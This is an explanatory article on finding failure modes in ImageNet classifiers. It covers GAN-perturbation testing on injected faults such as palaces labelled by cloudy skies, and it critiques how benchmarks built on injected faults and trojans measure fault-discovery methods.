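# Testing state-of-the-art ImageNet classifiers for unknown failure modes

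## ImageNet classifiers, failing tests and faults

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list. The usual measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of labelled test pictures for which its answer matches the label. Accuracy doesn't show which pictures the classifier gets wrong or whether they have anything in common. Two classifiers can both score 85% even if one makes scattered errors and the other fails on almost every picture of a particular kind that is rare in the test set. The second classifier would be of little use to someone whose pictures are mostly of that kind. Researchers in software testing and computer vision have tried to find such groups of pictures without knowing beforehand what they will be, and they usually test on ImageNet.

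### ImageNet and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a hierarchy of English concepts. ImageNet-1k is a 1,000-class subset chosen for an annual contest that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they searched for each class name on several image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. They kept the pictures that received a convincing majority. The classes have stayed the same since 2012, and 120 of them are dog breeds. There are 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows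 other objects.

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each combining its inputs using weights learned in training, and the last layer gives one score per class. A function called softmax then turns each score into a confidence by raising *e* to the power of the score and dividing by the sum of the same quantity over all 1,000 classes, so the confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the highest confidence is the predicted label. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a classifier of animals will label a picture of a car as an animal.

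Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as right only if the most confident class matches the label. Top-3 accuracy counts it as right if the label is among the three most confident classes, and top-5 accuracy, which the ImageNet contest used, if it is among the top five. The looser measures less often penalise a classifier for ranking another object in a cluttered photograph above the labelled one. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person, and the organisers then retired the classification contest.

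*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) tested EfficientNet-B4 with Noisy Student training, chosen as the most accurate classifier whose trained weights were publicly available. Its top-1 accuracy is 85.16%, compared with 76.15% for ResNet-50, an older network still commonly used for comparison. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the training method. A teacher network trained on the labelled images assigns labels to about 300 million unlabelled ones. A student network at least as large then trains on both sets, with distorted images and with parts of the network switched off at random. The student can serve as the next teacher. The largest network in that paper, EfficientNet-L2, reached 88.4%, so EfficientNet-B4 was a strong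 classifier in 2020 but not strictly the state of the art.

The highest reported accuracy has barely changed since then. The leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) ranks a fine-tuned model called CoCa first at 91.0%, a result that OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* dates to May 2022. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a new network trained on ImageNet-1k alone. General-purpose chat models that accept images can do worse than networks trained for the task. On 625 of the classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.4% for GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, and 90.1% for EVA-02, a network trained for the task.

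Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all. The contest's organisers had found only five errors in a sample of 1,500 test images, a difference that presumably has much to do with how strictly each team read the class definitions. On ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traces 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models to images flagged as mislabelled. When testers find that a strong classifier disagrees with a label, the disagreement may therefore be evidence that the label is wrong.

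### Failing cases, failure modes and faults

The classifier under test is the trained classifier being examined for failures. If it predicts "bee" for a photograph of a fly, that photograph is a failing test case. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) expresses this condition as f(x) ≠ O(x), where x is the image, f(x) is the predicted label and O(x) is the correct label. O is the test oracle, the source of the correct label, which can be a person, a dataset's annotation or an assumption.

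One failing case says little. EfficientNet-B4's 85.16% leaves about 7,400 of them in the validation set alone. A failure mode is a describable group of images on which the classifier fails more often than usual, such as flies on flowers. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, make this exact by comparing two error rates. For a class y and a description z, they require

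P(f(x) ≠ y, given z and y) > P(f(x) ≠ y, given y alone).

Flies on flowers are a failure mode if the classifier errs on them more often than on flies in general. A variant of this condition also specifies the wrong label, for example that the classifier labels flies on flowers "bee" more often than it does flies in general. Wiles and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 makes this error more often when the fly is on a flower.

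A fault is the property of the trained classifier that produces the failures. Here the likely fault is that the classifier relies on the flower. If many training photographs of bees include flowers, a flower helps predict the label "bee" even though it is not part of the bee. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and relying on it does not lower accuracy as long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

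Inferring a fault from a failure mode can go wrong. A classifier may have a higher error rate on flies on flowers because it responds to the blurred green background that close-ups of flowers tend to have, or because the flies that people photograph on flowers are more often the striped, bee-like kinds. In either case, a repair aimed at the flower would not address the cause.

Because the true fault is so hard to establish, researchers sometimes put one into a classifier on purpose, so that they know what there is to find. This is called an injected fault. Dunn and colleagues, for instance, trained a network on pictures of castles and palaces that they had labelled by the weather, with "palace" for a clear sky and "castle" for a cloudy one. A natural fault arises in ordinary training without anyone having designed it, so researchers have no known answer to check their findings against, and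 the fault may not involve anything as easy to name as the weather.

### The oracle problem

All of these definitions depend on knowing the correct label. The dataset supplies labels for the validation images, but a new image comes without one. This is the oracle problem. Better engineering would not remove it because, as Dunn and colleagues observe, if testers had a program that gave the correct label for every image, nobody would need to train the classifier. People can supply labels, but an automatic search may run through many thousands of images, and paying people to label them all soon becomes too expensive.

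Testing usually starts from a seed, a labelled image that the classifier gets right. A test input generator, a program that makes new images intended to cause failures, alters the seed slightly or harmlessly enough that the original label should still apply. If the classifier's prediction changes, the altered image counts as a failing case.

Most often, "slightly" means a small distance in pixel values. The generator may change the seed in any pattern as long as the size of the change stays under a limit. One measure of size is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Dunn and colleagues give typical ImageNet limits of 3 for the ℓ2 distance and 16/255 for the ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ2 distance of 3, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour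 value by about two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which nobody would notice. To find a harmful pattern, the generator calculates how the classifier's confidences respond to each pixel value, then moves all the values a little in the direction that favours a wrong answer, and repeats this until the prediction changes. The resulting images are called adversarial examples.

Adversarial training is the standard remedy. The training program generates such worst-case patterns as it goes and trains the network to give the right label anyway. This helps only partly, and it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In 2020 experiments by Dunn and colleagues, two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks scored 58% and 55% on ordinary images, compared with 76% for the normal version, and 35% and 30% under the kind of attack they had trained against. Changes to coarse features, such as an object's shape,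 also caused errors in these networks at about a third of the size needed with the ordinary ResNet-50.

A limit on pixel distance rules out every fault that appears only when something visible changes. Turning a clear sky cloudy alters a large part of the picture, so a search within the limit never tries it, and a classifier that uses the weather to distinguish palaces from castles can pass. Raising the limit does not help much, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Moving a dog across a lawn produces a very large distance without changing the label, yet Dunn and colleagues cite patterns with an ℓ2 distance of 22 that turn a picture into one of a different class. A limit loose enough to let the dog move would probably also admit pictures whose old label is wrong.

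The other common workaround is to apply a fixed change that a person has judged harmless, such as adding artificial fog, blurring or rotating the picture, adjusting its brightness, or covering part of it with a black square. These changes are plainly visible and often large in pixel terms, and they expose real weaknesses. For example, a classifier may fail whenever contrast is low. But a program applies each change in the same way to every picture, so it can't make changes that depend on the content, such as putting a flower under a fly. A more fundamental problem is that somebody has to specify each change in advance. The method therefore finds sensitivities that somebody already suspected, which makes it poorly suited to finding unknown failure modes.

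To test whether a classifier relies on a flower or the sky, a tester needs images in which such things vary while the class stays fixed. The tester can either find and label enough real photographs or make the images.

### Programs that make images

A generative model is a network that has learned from a large set of pictures to produce new ones like them. It typically works from a latent representation, a fairly short list of numbers that stands for a whole picture. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that a small change to the latent numbers can alter an object's pose, style or colour, whereas a small change to the pixels alters only some dots. A test input generator can therefore search among latent numbers and use the model to turn them into pictures.

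A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers, called latent numbers, into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two better and the generator to make them harder to separate, until the generated pictures look much like the real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label, so a tester can request a palace and use "palace" as the correct label for the resulting picture. The generator's early layers mostly affect objects and their arrangement, while later layers mostly affect edges, materials and colours. A GAN may never produce some kinds of picture found in its training data, and its pictures don't always match the requested label. In the 2020 experiments of Dunn and colleagues,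 five people voted on unaltered pictures from BigGAN, a conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. The majority rejected about 53 in every 192 as not showing the requested class.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion models make pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture in many small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to predict either the noise or the clean picture at each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step using the network's predictions. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels, which takes much less computation. Diffusion models are more stable to train than GANs and less likely to leave out parts of the data.

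Text-to-image models generate images from written prompts. In Stable Diffusion, one component turns the prompt into numbers, a second uses them to guide the step-by-step removal of noise, and a third decodes the result into an image. Raising the guidance scale makes the image follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. The prompt now serves as the oracle. Wiles and colleagues request "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", take "fly" as the correct label, and can add a flower to the image by adding a sentence to the prompt.

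The label of a generated picture is an assumption about what the picture shows, whatever method produced it. Testers judge whether such a picture is a fair test by its validity, label preservation and realism. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's set of classes. It preserves its label if it still shows the class that the seed showed. It is realistic to the extent that it looks like a photograph. For example, if a generator bends a handwritten 9 into a clear 4, the result is valid but has not preserved its label, and a classifier that answers "4" is correct. If the generator produces a scribble, the result is invalid and no answer would be right. A crudely altered picture of a dog that anyone would still recognise as a dog is valid but unrealistic, and researchers disagree about how much an error on such a picture should count.

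## Generating failing images by perturbing a GAN, tried on eight injected faults

A tester can use a generative model to vary features of an image, such as the sky over a palace, without deciding beforehand which features to vary. Isaac Dunn's Oxford thesis, *Testing deep image classifiers using generative machine learning* (2022), describes two ways to do this. One is to train a new generative network to output failing images directly. The other is to take an already trained generative network, keep its weights fixed, and adjust the values passing through it as it makes an image. In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues tried the second method on eight classifiers, each with a fault they had injected.

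### How the search works

The ready-made network is BigGAN, which turns a list of random numbers z and a requested class y into a 512 by 512 pixel picture, written g(z, y). The program draws z at random and sets y to palace. The resulting picture is the seed, so the tester needs no labelled photograph to start from and can generate as many seeds as computing time allows. The program discards any seed that the classifier under test misclassifies.

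BigGAN makes the picture in 18 layers. Each layer takes the block of numbers that the previous layer produced, called activations, and computes a new block from it:

g = g₁₈ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁

Here g₁ acts first and g₁₈ produces the pixels. To alter the picture, the program adds a further block of numbers, pᵢ, to the output of layer i. If a stands for whatever layer i receives, the altered layer is

g′ᵢ(a) = gᵢ(a) + pᵢ

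The next layer takes the altered activations as input, and the program adds another block to that layer's output. Together these blocks form the perturbation, p. When every number in p is 0, the result is the seed. In these experiments the program altered the outputs of only the first six of the generator's 18 layers. Earlier testers who used GANs mostly varied the generator's input numbers, which allowed fewer kinds of change.

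The early layers were chosen because they determine a picture's broad layout. The GAN that Dunn and colleagues used for faces in 2020 starts with a grid of 4 by 4 cells and doubles it seven times to reach 512 by 512, and BigGAN has the same general design. Each cell of the first grid covers a sixteenth of the finished picture, so the grid can hold roughly where a building stands, its shape and what lies behind it, but not bricks or blades of grass. The later layers add detail to fit that layout. If an early perturbation makes the area above the roof cloudy, the later layers draw a cloud that stops at the edge of the towers. In one example from the 2020 paper, the program altered all 18 layers to change a classifier's prediction from "volcano" to "goldfish". The coarse changes darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and put a rocky outcrop in the foreground, while the fine ones slightly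 flattened the volcano's curve and adjusted the texture of the trees and rocks.

Without the restriction, the search would probably not have changed the sky. In the 2020 experiments, changing an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction took an average perturbation of size 4.2 when the search could perturb all 18 layers, and 89 when it could perturb only the first six. An ordinary classifier is so sensitive to fine texture that a search that can alter texture rarely needs to alter anything else.

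The program next needs a measure of how close it is to a failure. Dunn and colleagues choose a particular wrong class t in advance, such as "castle" for a palace, and require the classifier to predict it by a clear margin c. If x is the altered picture and f_t(x) the classifier's confidence in class t, the quantity to reduce is

L(p) = (the highest f_y(x) among all classes y other than t) − f_t(x) + c

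The search succeeds when L falls below 0. For example, if c is 0.3 and the classifier gives the seed a confidence of 0.80 for "palace" and 0.15 for "castle", L is 0.80 − 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.95. If a perturbation lowers "palace" to 0.30 and raises "castle" to 0.66, L becomes −0.06 and the search stops. The margin c excludes near ties, and fixing the wrong class in advance lets the tester investigate what separates two particular classes.

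The program reduces L by adjusting p in small steps while keeping the weights of both networks fixed. A search for adversarial examples adjusts pixels in much the same way, but this program works back from the classifier's output to the pixels and then on through the generator. The tester therefore needs the classifier's weights as well as its outputs.

Nothing in L prevents the program from turning the palace into a real castle, in which case "castle" would be the right answer. The safeguard is a limit on the size of the perturbation. Strung out into one long list, the numbers in p must satisfy

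‖p‖₂ < ε

This has the same form as the ℓ2 limit on pixels, but it applies to activations inside the generator, where a modest change can alter half the picture. In the 2020 version, the limit ε starts at 1. After each step the program multiplies it by 1.03 and adds 0.1, so it reaches about 80 after 100 steps, a typical length for a search. The program also scales each number in p to the usual spread of the activation it alters, because adding 0.5 matters much more to an activation that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 than to one that ranges from −1 to 1. In 2021 Dunn and colleagues found that L did not need a penalty on the size of p, because a search that starts from zero and takes small steps usually finds a failure while p is still small. The limit makes a change of class less likely but does not rule it out. In their earlier trials, people judged that about 80% of the altered pictures still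 showed the seed's class.

### Putting the faults in

With each of the eight injected faults, the classifier distinguishes two classes by an irrelevant feature instead of by the objects themselves. Dunn and colleagues chose features that a person can name and confined each fault to one pair of classes, so that they could check whether a test had revealed the fault.

The researchers injected each fault by further training an already trained classifier on several hundred hand-picked ImageNet photographs, some of them deliberately mislabelled where the fault required it. For the castle and palace classifier, they labelled photographs with clear skies "palace" and those with cloudy skies "castle", regardless of the building shown.

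They then checked that the classifiers had learned the bias, using two small sets of photographs held out from training. One set had the same bias as the training photographs and the other had the reverse, with cloudy skies paired with "palace". A classifier that relies on the sky should do well on the first set and badly on the second, while one that relies on the architecture should do about equally well on both. Dunn and colleagues report that the classifiers had learned the intended biases, but they do not give the accuracies.

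This check shows that the classifier depends on something that varies with the weather in photographs, which may not be the clouds. Clear skies are bluer and tend to come with brighter walls and harder shadows. A classifier that used wall brightness would pass the same check, because the reversed set also reverses the brightness.

### One classifier step by step

To test the castle and palace classifier, the program first uses BigGAN to generate a palace. It keeps only seeds that the classifier labels "palace", and because the classifier is supposed to give that label to images with clear skies, most of these seeds should have clear skies. The program then sets the target to "castle" and adjusts BigGAN's first six layers, following whichever changes raise the confidence for "castle" fastest. It is given no information about the weather, but if the classifier relies on the sky, adding cloud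 should be one of those changes.

The search ends with two pictures, the seed and the failing image. A person compares them. If the palace is still a palace and the sky has become noticeably cloudier, the test counts as revealing the fault. This happened in 67 of 100 tests. In another 100 tests the program started from castles and aimed for "palace", and the sky noticeably cleared in 73. (At one point the paper describes the scoring with the direction reversed, apparently by a slip.)

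In the remaining 33 palace tests, the classifier changed its answer to "castle" although the person saw no clear increase in cloud. So even in a classifier trained to rely on the sky, the search found other changes that caused wrong answers, and a tester looking through the results would see those too.

Each test took 0.8 minutes on average with one graphics processor. The 200 tests for one classifier therefore took about two hours and 40 minutes, and testing all eight classifiers took about 21 hours. Larger steps would speed up the search but make the tests cruder.

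### Detection rates for the eight faults

The table gives the results for all eight classifiers, ordered by the average of the two rates. Each percentage is out of 100 tests. "First to second" means the seed showed the class named first and the program aimed for the class named second.

| Rule for the training labels | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if they are dull | 94% | 88% |
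| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf if the setting is snow, husky if it is grass | 68% | 36% |
| Screen if it is switched on, monitor if it is off | 48% | 32% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if there are none | 69% | 11% |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if it is out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if it is on the left | 15% | 16% |
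| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |

Over all 1,600 tests the rate is 44%, but it varies with the type of fault. The three faults with the highest rates concern colour or background, which cover much of the picture and can change gradually, while the three with the lowest rates concern the arrangement of an object or one of its parts. A search can make a sky slightly cloudier at each step, and each step can bring the classifier slightly closer to predicting "castle". Moving a mug's handle gradually from right to left, however, would mean passing through pictures of a mug with no handle or with two, which may be why a search that proceeds by small improvements seldom produces that change.

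Dunn and colleagues offer two explanations for the low rates. The first is that the classifier may have learned a different feature from the intended one, which appeared alongside it in the few hundred training photographs and was easier to use. In that case, the fault listed in the table is not the fault in the classifier. The second is that BigGAN is bad at making the required change. They apply the second explanation to the oranges and lemons, where the program often removed leaves from around an orange but rarely added them around a lemon, probably because BigGAN seldom draws lemons with leaves.

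If the classifier learned another feature, the search may have worked, and the scorers were looking for the wrong thing. If BigGAN cannot make the change, the search would also miss a natural fault of the same kind. The detection rates do not show which explanation is right. A test that edited only the handle in a set of photographs and checked whether the prediction changed would show this, but the paper does not report one.

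A better generator might remove some blind spots. Dunn and colleagues point out that their method does not depend on a GAN, and that a GAN with gaps in what it can generate can still reveal faults outside those gaps. Maryam and colleagues compared generative models as sources of test images in 2024 and found that diffusion models produced more valid failing images for ImageNet than simpler types did. Their comparison did not involve handles or leaves, so it only suggests that a better generator would raise the low rates.

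### Scoring by eye, without a control

The authors calculated the percentages by comparing each seed with its failing image and counting the cases where they found the change noticeable. They knew which feature they had injected and which way it should move. They acknowledge that this involves some subjectivity, and they published many of the pictures, marking the ones they had counted, so that readers could judge. They describe no panel of independent judges like the one in their 2020 experiments, although deciding whether an image is "noticeably cloudier" is arguably harder than deciding whether it is "still a palace". In 2020 they also remarked that these changes are difficult to interpret from still pictures, and Dunn and colleagues released animations for that reason.

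Dunn and colleagues argue that a rate need not be near 100% to matter, only well above the 0% they assign to existing methods. That 0% rests more on logic than on measurement, since existing methods cannot make changes such as clouding a sky. Dunn and colleagues add that even if their judgements were biased, their method still detects the faults some of the time.

This establishes that the method can make kinds of picture that the older methods cannot. To tell whether those pictures reveal the injected fault, one would also need to know how often the same search makes the sky cloudier when the classifier has no injected fault. If that happened in 10 of 100 palace tests, the injected fault would account for most of the 67, but if it happened in 60, the fault would account for very few. Dunn and colleagues did not report this rate. They ran the search on an unmodified EfficientNet-B4 with the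 same pairs of classes and obtained at least 200 failing images for each pair, but they did not score these for clouds, colours or handles. They released their program as *Software Artifact for Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), so somebody else could make the count.

There are three reasons to expect a control rate above zero. First, any perturbation of the early layers is likely to disturb the background, and some disturbances will go in the expected direction by chance. Second, ordinary photographs may already contain the injected associations. For example, ash and smoke could well make the colours in pictures of volcanoes duller than those in pictures of the Alps. A classifier with no injected fault might have learned to use that difference, and the search would then dull the colours of an alp. Third, BigGAN also learned from ImageNet and may change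 two things together. If making a building more castle-like also tends to add clouds, the clouds will appear whether or not they affect the prediction.

Running each test in both directions provides part of the missing control. The rate is 94% from alp to volcano and 88% from volcano to alp, with the colours moving in opposite directions. If perturbing BigGAN tended to dull the colours of any picture, whatever the classifier and the target, the first rate would be high and the second low, so such a tendency cannot explain both. The same reasoning supports the result for the sky. It gives much less support to the result for the leaves, because rates of 69% in one direction and 11% in the other are what one would expect if perturbations tended to remove small objects from around a fruit. It also does not rule out associations already present in the photographs, because those would reverse when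 the target did.

The counts for the handles and the slopes are low enough for small errors to matter. With 100 tests in each group, a rate of 15% is not reliably different from a control rate of 10%, and a scorer who hoped to see a handle move could account for the difference. Mixing in tests from an unmodified classifier, and hiding from the scorers which tests were which, would address this bias. Training another classifier on the reversed rule, with "palace" for cloudy skies and "castle" for clear ones, and running the same search would control for associations in the photographs. If the sky over the palaces then cleared as the label changed to "castle", an ordinary link between castles and clouds could not explain it.

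## What injected-fault benchmarks can and cannot show

If someone ran those controls and found that the search clouds the sky mainly for classifiers that rely on the sky, that would show the search can find this kind of fault, but not that it finds the faults strong classifiers acquire in ordinary training. The reasons for doubt apply to most benchmarks built on injected faults.

Researchers can inject only faults that they can describe, so whoever scores the test knows what to look for. Injected faults also tend to be few, strongly learned and tied to one easily understood feature. Natural faults may have none of these properties, and nobody has a description of them beforehand. Finding injected faults therefore shows only that a method can detect one kind of fault. Missing them is more informative, because a method that misses a strong, simple fault will probably also miss a weak, obscure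 one.

Each premise is a factual claim about how researchers build and score these tests, so one can check it against published benchmarks.

### Faults that somebody could describe

In the best-known ImageNet example, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is an injected fault that makes the network output a chosen label when a chosen trigger is present. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into an image, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as a jaguar's coat. The other four were objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada". For the pasted pictures and the styles, the researchers altered about one training image in 3,000, and for each object they relabelled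 about one in 1,500. They then trained the network on the data for two more passes, which implanted the trojans and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. They chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise.

The benchmark in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) ties the fault to its description even more closely. It contains 130 object recognisers whose faults were programmed in rather than learned. Each one combines an ordinary object detector with a second network that checks a condition, such as whether a bird is on a beach. If the condition fails, the program lowers the detector's score. For most of these models, the condition is a typed phrase. The 18 types of fault, which include reliance on colour, material, background and the sex of a person in the picture, come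 from weaknesses that researchers had already documented.

Natural faults may have no such description. Dunn and colleagues argue that training does not reward a network for using intelligible features. To tell lions from sunflowers, a network does not need the concept of a leg if fur texture works better, and fur is visible even when the legs are hidden. They therefore expect the most useful shortcuts to be mostly unintelligible. Their argument rests on how training works, and people can certainly name some natural faults. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detection network whose answers depended on the type of X-ray scanner. Such cases can't show how common nameable faults are, because researchers can only report the faults they manage to describe.

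Li and colleagues provide some evidence that an automated agent describes familiar faults better than unusual ones. Their agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes a feature that a recogniser might rely on, generates and edits images to test the proposal, and revises it if the scores don't fit. Some of the 130 recognisers have a deliberately unusual fault, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. The agent's descriptions predicted the behaviour of these recognisers less well than they did for the more stereotyped counterparts. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations are a likely reason. A benchmark of well-known shortcuts will therefore tend to overstate how well such an agent performs on unknown ones.

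### Scorers who know the answer

Casper and colleagues used their trojans to compare nine tools that synthesise images intended to show what pushes a network towards a given class. For each trojan, the researchers told the tool which class to investigate. One hundred people per tool then looked at its ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% with any single tool. Their task was also much easier than finding a natural fault in the same network, where a tester would have 1,000 classes to investigate and no list of options.

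Adebayo and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge matters. They trained networks on X-rays and on photographs of dogs, after adding an irrelevant signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then examined three kinds of explanation. The first maps the pixels that most affected the answer. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. The third ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

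Two hundred people judged dog-breed classifiers with one of three kinds of explanation or none, rating from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use. The researchers had warned some of them about possible irrelevant signals. Only the people who had both TCAV results and the warning rejected a faulty classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. The median was 3 for people who saw TCAV results without the warning, 3 for the other two kinds of explanation with or without it, and 4 for people who saw no explanation. The explanations made unwarned people somewhat more doubtful, but those who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a 3. TCAV is also limited to testing for concepts that someone has already thought of.

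The pixel maps could also highlight the tag when the classifier ignored it, which Adebayo and colleagues found by testing classifiers without the fault. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The simplest kind of map scored 0.71 for the dog classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted would have suspected a fault in both.

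*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may reveal an unknown spurious correlation. It uses a measure that can compare all types of explanation. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Explanations of a faulty classifier can differ from those of a sound one, but that difference may not help someone who has only the faulty classifier and doesn't know what to look for.

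The scoring formula can also rely on knowing the injected fault. Many benchmarks test methods that sort labelled images into slices with many errors. They score these methods by Precision@10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known faulty group. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) injected faults into chest X-ray classifiers, let their method return up to five slices and reported the one with the highest Precision@10. In their main tests, the faulty group made up 20% of the test images. Ten images drawn at random would include two from that group on average, but the best of five such draws would average about 3.5. A tester who did not know the faulty group could not tell which of the five slices scored highest.

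### Few faults, strongly learned

Most of these faults are strong. When Casper and colleagues added the triggers to validation images, the pasted pictures and styles produced the chosen label 82% to 100% of the time. The four objects, which the researchers consider the most realistic triggers, did so only 31% to 43% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues counted a classifier as faulty only if adding the signal switched more than 85% of suitable images to the chosen class. Liu and colleagues kept only classifiers whose accuracy differed by at least 10% between images with and without the chosen attribute.

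Stronger injected faults are easier to find. Li and colleagues could set how far the score fell when the condition was not met, and the agent's descriptions were less accurate at the weaker setting. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that networks learn trojans especially strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real bug.

Results also depend on how many faults a benchmark injects. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson et al., 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a benchmark made from drawings of coloured shapes. A small network learns to decide whether a drawing contains a square, but the researchers mislabel every training drawing of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained network gets almost every drawing of that kind wrong and about 99% of the others right. The researchers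 ran four methods for finding slices on 100 such set-ups, each with one, two or three failure modes. All four methods found a smaller share of the failure modes as the number rose, often because they merged several into one slice. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used a single fault.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in ten further recognisers with two faults each. In five, the full score required both features, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and the agent identified both in four of them. In the other five, either feature was enough, and the agent identified both in only one, probably because it stopped once it had found one that worked. The numbers are small, but the second arrangement seems closer to a natural classifier, which may have several independent shortcuts to the same label.

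Researchers also discard faults that networks fail to learn. Plumb and colleagues repeated their experiment on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They trained networks to detect animals but to fail on a broad group, such as zebras, or a narrower one, such as elephants with people. The networks learned all the intended faults in only 65 of 90 set-ups, and the researchers left out the rest. Networks learned narrow faults less often when there were several faults to learn. Narrow faults made up 54% of the learned faults in set-ups with one fault and 40% in set-ups with three. The faults that remain in such a benchmark are therefore broader and stronger than the ones its designers intended to inject.

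The way researchers inject a fault may also matter. Liu and colleagues tried three ways, comparing their method, with images alone as input, to a baseline that treats all the test images as one group. The method scored 0.57 against the baseline's 0.47 when an irrelevant object correlated with the label, 0.62 against 0.30 when one kind of image was rare in training, and 0.67, the same as the baseline, when some images had wrong labels. Each test used a different diagnosis, so it isn't certain why the gains differed, but generalising from one kind of injected fault to another would be risky. SpotCheck uses wrong labels throughout, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether faults made this way resemble natural ones.

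### What only known faults allow researchers to measure

Despite these limitations, only injected faults let us count what a method missed, because we have the full list of faults it should have found. If a method reports three real failure modes in an unmodified classifier, nobody knows how many others there were to find.

SpotCheck has that list, and Plumb and colleagues used it to define a discovery rate. A slice belongs to a true failure mode if at least 80% of the slice's images come from it. The method has found the failure mode if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. With M true failure modes,

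discovery rate = (number of failure modes found) / M

They also counted false discoveries, which are slices that belong to no true failure mode. They could not do this for the COCO photographs, because a slice that matches none of the injected faults might still belong to a failure mode that nobody injected.

Known faults also let researchers change one thing at a time. For example, all four methods did worse when a failure mode depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the drawing. These methods don't generate images, so a weak generator may not be the only reason the search with BigGAN seldom revealed the fault involving the mug's handle.

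Scores over many set-ups can also rank methods, and other researchers have used SpotCheck to do this. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), for instance, uses it to compare a new method with PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues proposed. A ranking is useful to a tester only if it holds for natural faults, and one study addresses this directly.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, trained a network on COCO without injecting any faults. They used PlaneSpot and an older method, Domino, to find slices with many errors, with random sets of errors as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 images from each slice and described where the network seemed to fail. The researchers collected other images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was more than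 20 points lower than on the class as a whole.

| Method | Injected faults found, drawings | Injected faults found, COCO | Correct descriptions of natural errors, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 49% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | not tested |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 73% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | not tested |
| Random errors | not tested | not tested | 35% |

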